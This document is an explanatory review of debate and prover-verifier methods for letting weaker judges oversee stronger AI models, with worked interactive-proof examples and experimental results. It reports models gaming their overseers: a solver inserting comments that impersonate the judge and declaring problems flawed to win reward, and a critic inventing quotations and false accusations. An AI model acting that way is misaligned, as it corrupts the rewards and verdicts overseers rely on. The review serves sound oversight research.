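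So the training makes deception harder, but a longer search or a more capable prover might still fool the verifier. This matters for independence of capability, because next year's generator may be stronger than any the verifier trained against. Anil and colleagues warned that systems trained this way could behave unexpectedly if developers deploy them before the game has reached an equilibrium, and nobody knows how to confirm that it has for large neural networks.

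Some checks have a guaranteed minimum chance of catching an error, whatever the prover does. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. If the schedule must meet 20 requirements and breaks at least one, checking a requirement at random will expose the problem at least 5 percent of the time. The analysis also allows for mistakes by the person checking. But the guarantee depends on the task having a list of requirements that can each be checked, and an argument in ordinary language rarely has one.

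### Training without an answer key

Both versions of the game need an answer key to distinguish the helpful prover's successes from the sneaky prover's. If the key is wrong on a problem, the provers' roles are reversed, so the helpful prover is rewarded for defending the wrong answer and the verifier learns to accept it.

Grade-school mathematics has reliable answer keys, but people most need help with tasks that have none. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on many subjects with known answers will also write checkable solutions elsewhere. They trained on only one fairly easy set of problems, so they did not test this. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, extended the games to checking code, a harder task but one where researchers can still establish many of the right answers.

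As Leike feared with AI assistants, a capable model might write honestly only on problems it identifies as ones people can check. Even a prover with no intention of doing this may explain arithmetic clearly but not a research plan, and a verifier trained on arithmetic may not detect the lack of clarity.

### Correct answers without a short explanation

A grade-school problem has a solution a few lines long, so a prover can always find one that a person can check in 45 seconds. Other correct answers may have no explanation that is so easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues mention face recognition, where you can recognize a friend immediately but would struggle to prove in words that the face is theirs. The claim that a program has no bugs is another example.

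A sound verifier that can read only short arguments must reject any answer that has no valid short explanation, however good the prover is. Training against this verifier then encourages the prover to choose a different answer that is easier to defend, or to try to get an argument accepted with the difficult part left out. A translator cannot solve this problem, because there is no valid short explanation for it to produce.

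The legibility tax therefore has two possible causes. Kim and Lee's results suggest that better training may remove the part that comes from making one model solve and explain at the same time. The part that comes from the task itself will remain as long as the verifier has to read the whole explanation. A verifier could avoid some of that reading if another strong model pointed out the step most likely to be wrong.

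## Debate between strong models before a weaker judge

A verifier can check a claim it could never work through alone if it can question the generator. Computer scientists call this exchange an *interactive proof* and the generator the *prover*. The prover may have unlimited computing power, while the verifier has very little and cannot assume the prover's answers are true. But the verifier can choose its questions at random, and a prover that makes one false claim has to defend it with further false claims that are easier to catch.

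### Checking a sum without adding it up

The standard example is the *sum-check protocol*. Take the polynomial

g(x, y) = xy + x

and suppose a prover claims to know what its values add up to when x and y are each 0 or 1. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 101 counts. The four values are 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the true sum is 3. A verifier could easily add these up itself, but with 100 variables there would be about 10³⁰ values.

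With an honest prover, the protocol runs as follows:

1. The prover adds up g over both values of y, which leaves x + 2x = 3x, and sends this polynomial. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 0 and 3, add up to the claimed 3.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100 for x, say 10. Since 3x is then 30, the prover now has to show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 30.
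3. The prover sends g(10, y) = 10y + 10. The verifier checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are 10 and 20, add up to 30.
4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 7. The prover's polynomial gives 80. The verifier calculates g(10, 7) = 70 + 10 = 80 itself and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 4. Sending 3x would fail the first check, so it has to send a false polynomial, such as 2x + 1, whose values 1 and 3 add up to 4. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, even modulo a prime like 101, and these two meet at x = 1. If the verifier happens to pick 1, the false polynomial gives the true value and the prover can answer honestly from then on. But if the verifier picks 10, the false polynomial gives 21 instead of 30, and the prover has to defend another wrong sum. It might send 11y + 5, which meets the true line 10y + 10 only at y = 5. If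 the verifier then picks 7, the prover's line gives 82, but the verifier calculates 80 and rejects the claim.

The prover has at most a 1 in 101 chance of escaping detection at each of the two random choices, so its lie succeeds with probability at most 2/101, or about 2 percent. A large enough prime makes this probability as small as desired. The bound holds however capable the prover is.

The check depends on the verifier keeping each random number private until the prover has sent its polynomial. A prover that knew the first number would be 10 could send 88x + 59. Modulo 101, this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, and its value at 10 is the true one, 30.

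In 1990 Adi Shamir used this protocol to prove the theorem IP = PSPACE. It means that an efficient verifier can check, by questioning a prover, exactly the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. But the claim must be precise enough to turn into a polynomial, and nobody knows how to do that for a claim like "this research plan is sound".

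### An opponent instead of random questions

In debate, a second strong model decides which parts of the first model's answer the judge should check. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI agents to debate a question before a human judge. Each agent gives an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the winner of this zero-sum game.

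For example, suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers below 16. (There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.) The judge can tell whether a single number is prime but doesn't want to test them all. So Alice has to divide her claim, and Bob chooses which half to dispute:

1. Alice says that there are four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second half.
2. Alice says that there is one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob again disputes the second half.
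3. Alice says that there is one in 12 and 13, and one in 14 and 15. Bob disputes the last pair.
4. Alice says that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 = 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

Each step halves the range, so a debate about all the numbers with up to 100 binary digits would take about 100 steps. The judge learns that Alice's number is wrong without learning how many primes there are. If her number had been right, Bob would have had no false claim to point to.

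Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE if the judge is efficient and both sides play perfectly. Interactive proofs can settle the same problems, but a debate judge needs no random numbers. Irving and colleagues hoped that debates in ordinary language would work similarly, because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they called this an empirical question. In a first experiment, two agents debated which digit an image showed, and the judge, a small classifier, saw only six pixels. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. The agents chose which pixels to reveal but could not lie about them, and Irving and colleagues warned that debate works only if the evidence agents reveal is genuine.

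The judge may need to read remarkably little of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a computation made up of s simple logical steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob chose, its two inputs and its result, which takes

log₂(s) + 3

bits. For a computation of about a million steps, that is 23 bits. However, Alice has to carry out the whole computation, and Bob has to know where the error is.

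### Errors that neither side can find

Bob may know that there is an error without being able to locate it. Before Weis factored RSA-896, a quick test could show that the number was not prime, but nobody knew its factors. Suppose Alice had claimed that it was prime, divided the possible factors up to its square root into a million ranges, and claimed that each range contained no factor. She could have done this without knowing the factors. Exactly one of the claims about the ranges would have been false. Bob would have had to factor the number to keep picking the range that contained a factor as the debate narrowed, and a guess at the first step would have had a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

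Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this as the *obfuscated arguments problem* in December 2020, after it came up in experiments with debate. In the example, Bob could run the quick test, but the rules of this kind of debate require him to point to a specific false step. The judge cannot take Bob's word that an error exists somewhere, since a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long, correct argument.

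The 2018 theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the error. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops this assumption. In its protocols, the honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more, but the debaters have to write out in full an argument that a person could check. For a large change to a program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

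In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the short debates. Alice still divides her argument into smaller claims, but Bob now only estimates how likely each claim is to be true, rather than having to find the false one. Alice then must choose an estimate, say whether it is too high or too low, and debate that claim further. If she cannot reliably find a bad estimate, Bob wins.

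In the factoring example, Bob could give each of the million claims a probability of 99.9999 percent, which implies that about one of them is false. Alice doesn't know where the factor is, so she cannot tell which estimate to attack. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always produce estimates that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth, using not much more computation than she does.

But this method also defeats some correct arguments. If the number were prime, all million claims would be true, and each of Bob's estimates would be off by only one in a million. Alice could gain almost nothing by attacking any single estimate, but together the errors would still cast doubt on her conclusion. An honest Alice is therefore guaranteed to win only if she has a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. A program with many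 overlapping tests can meet this condition, because a little doubt about each test still leaves good reason to trust the code. When only unstable arguments are available, the protocol rejects both correct and incorrect ones, giving up completeness to preserve soundness.

The first version of the main theorem mistakenly defined stability using conditional probabilities (how likely one claim is given others) instead of the probability of each claim by itself. Three researchers who found and fixed the error joined as authors, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

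### What the theorems assume about the judge

All these theorems assume that the judge answers every sufficiently simple question correctly, which people and language models do not. In a debate, even a judge with a low average error rate can be led to the wrong answer. Suppose a judge evaluates 99 percent of simple claims correctly. If a debate could end at any of a million such claims, the judge would get 10,000 of them wrong, and a dishonest debater would need to reach only one. The honest debater can try to steer the debate away from those claims only if it knows which ones the judge gets wrong.

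As in training against a fixed checker, systematic mistakes by the judge can do much more harm than random ones. The protocols also assume that each side debates well, but training may stop before either has learned to. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out how developers might argue that a model trained by debate is honest. That argument depends on a reliable reward from the debates and on assumptions about how training converges, how well the models explore and whether they can avoid obfuscated arguments.

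Irving and colleagues described their results from complexity theory as "analogies only". Experiments are needed to find out whether debate helps a human or model judge.

### Early experiments and the scaling laws

Most experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone who asks one AI model a question and decides whether to accept its answer is in the same position as the judge in consultancy.

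In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Debate helped weaker judges, both human and AI, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tried tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On these tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Much of the benefit in the first study may therefore have come from debaters quoting passages the judge could not read. That is useful, but it does not show that the judge became better at checking an argument.

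Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability widens. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, in which a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. They also analysed *nested* oversight, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarizes the results for four games: debate, the party game mafia, finding a hidden backdoor in code, and a wargame. At the same Elo gap, nested oversight succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in all four games as the supervised model became stronger.

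Nesting makes each gap smaller but adds steps that can fail. If each step succeeded 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five steps in a five-step chain would succeed only 59 percent of the time.

### People who look for confirmation

A judge who already believes a model's wrong answer can become more confident in it after looking for evidence. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 people 48 questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knew its answers were usually right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

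GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time. After their research, participants were right 73 or 74 percent of the time, depending on the group, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose during the research even when the answer was wrong. Many took the lack of contradicting information as support for the answer. One wrote that no information had specifically disputed the AI's answer, so the only possible conclusion was that the AI was right.

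Half the participants also received a list of research questions from GPT-4, meant to help them check its answer. The list did not improve their results. For wrong answers, experts thought that only 39 percent of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

These participants did not see a debate, but the same team ran a smaller experiment that came close to one. In it, 192 people could chat with GPT-3.5 about difficult questions, and half of them also saw the model's arguments for both possible answers. Those who saw the arguments were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for those who did not and 75 percent for the model alone. The arguments may have helped a little, but there is no sign that people could pick out the model's mistakes.

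Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential experiment from 2022 in which people working with a model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On the factual questions, people did best when they did not talk to the model and got worse with each exchange. They could have got the combined result by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy no longer checks the model's answers once the model knows more than its supervisor about everything.

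### People changed their minds, and models often didn't benefit

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate against judges' prior beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Across all the experiments, 507 human judges each saw one debate or consultancy. About half held a false general belief that made the false statement more plausible, such as the belief that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

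The table shows how often judges chose the true statement. These model judges had no instructions to hold a particular belief:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

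Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The accuracy of people who saw a consultancy did not improve, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. So debate helped people overcome false beliefs, but after a debate they were only about 8 points better than guessing. Judges who were at least 85 percent confident were right more often, 75 percent of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of the total.

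Taking a vote among several people helped more. Carro and colleagues weighted each person's vote by confidence and found that the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debates to 65.3 percent afterwards. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing. Panels of identical model judges did not improve with size, as one would expect from judges that make the same errors.

The comparison between people and models is less clear than the paper's title suggests. The model judges probably knew most of the facts from training, which left little room for improvement. Carro and colleagues also tried giving models false beliefs through instructions, and debate then helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Claude Sonnet 4. But the instructions told the models both to hold a belief and to revise it if the arguments were good enough, so a model that kept the belief may just have been following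 the first part.

### When a critic helps a weaker model

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with a stronger baseline. In many consultancy experiments, the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time, which makes it an unusually bad adviser. In their experiments, the generator, called the proposer, gave and defended its own answer. Debate added a critic, which could agree or disagree. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples.

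They scored the judge's verdicts with macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything does badly. The last column shows how many points debate added compared with consultancy:

| Task | Proposer and critic | Solved alone | Judge | Solved alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | 14.0 |
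| Code | gpt-oss-120B | 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.5% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | 15.7 |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt. Changes of 1.4 and −0.2 points could be due to chance. Where debate helped, it reduced the judge's false-accept rate by 7 to 10 points without making the judge reject many more correct answers.

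The Gemini result is especially relevant because the judge could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet a critic made it much better at judging a model that solved five in eight. On these puzzles, a critic can point to a specific example that the proposed rule does not fit, and the judge can check that example without knowing the right rule.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic had written. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. In a sample of correct verdicts, the successful judges had worked through the problem themselves in at least 91 percent of the debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic but in only 16 to 31 percent with one, because it tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

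This explanation rests on only five pairings, so it is still a hypothesis. In a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems and described the condition as a minimum capability that the judge must reach. The critics were also free to give their honest opinion, and the successful judges scored within three points of the critic itself. A judge that relies so heavily on a critic would be vulnerable to one that wanted to mislead it.

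Later exchanges rarely changed the verdict. In 94 to 99 percent of cases, judges who saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's first response gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate, so one good critique may be enough when nobody is training a model on the result.

A judge can also reach the correct verdict by accepting an argument that misidentifies the error. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) introduces five datasets to test for this, in which experts identified the errors in long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Some of the examples are arguments that correctly call a program wrong but blame the wrong part of it. The experts' labels let researchers measure whether a critic wins by finding mistakes or by sounding convincing.

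### Training with a critic

Debate was originally a way to train models, and a weak judge is most likely to fail during training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an early test, reports that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters trained against each other. Training a single consultant to persuade the judge produced no such gain.

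Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic can protect a fixed judge from reward hacking. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the reward. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems, and the model in training soon surpassed it.

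In the ordinary version, the model played Alice, who wrote a solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticized the solution before the vote and received the remaining share. If six of the eight votes favoured Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Only a separate RLVR run, included for comparison, used the correct answers in training.

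Without Bob, Alice soon learned to fool the judge. She declared problems flawed and inserted comments that pretended to come from the judge, and by 30 percent of the way through training about 90 percent of her solutions contained impersonation of this kind. Her reward rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak:

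| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as the reward (RLVR) | 77.3% |

Peak accuracy rises by only about 2 points, which closes 45 percent of the gap to RLVR. The stability is more valuable, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and so would not know when to stop the ordinary version.

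This partly answers the concern that a fixed verifier falls behind as the generator trains. The judge stayed fixed, but the advice it received improved along with the generator. Training both roles together seems to matter, because in early trials a critic that did not learn worked no better than no critic.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning first and limiting its reply to 50 words. One critique protected this judge less well than it had the stronger one. Letting Alice reply to Bob brought her accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge and one critique. Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found that rebuttals add nothing, but their successful judges could already check a critique themselves, and their study did not cover training.

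However, Bob did not become an honest critic. In front of the weaker judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution and wrote false accusations in capital letters. With the standard judge, he mostly pointed out skipped steps and quibbled over the wording of problems. Telling him to confirm correct solutions made no difference by the end, because he was rewarded only for votes against Alice. In a concurrent study that Kenton and colleagues discuss, the critic also learned to win with spurious objections, although the solver still became more accurate.

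Another experiment casts doubt on the claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute. Kenton and colleagues kept Alice's solutions fixed and used the correct answers to reward Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whether Alice was right or wrong. Bob could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but he learned to persuade the judge only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its votes were too noisy.

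The method also needed a length limit on Bob's critiques. Without one, they grew longer and longer, and the judge, which favoured long texts, sided with Bob on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but some errors take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues expect that, with current models and protocols, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.
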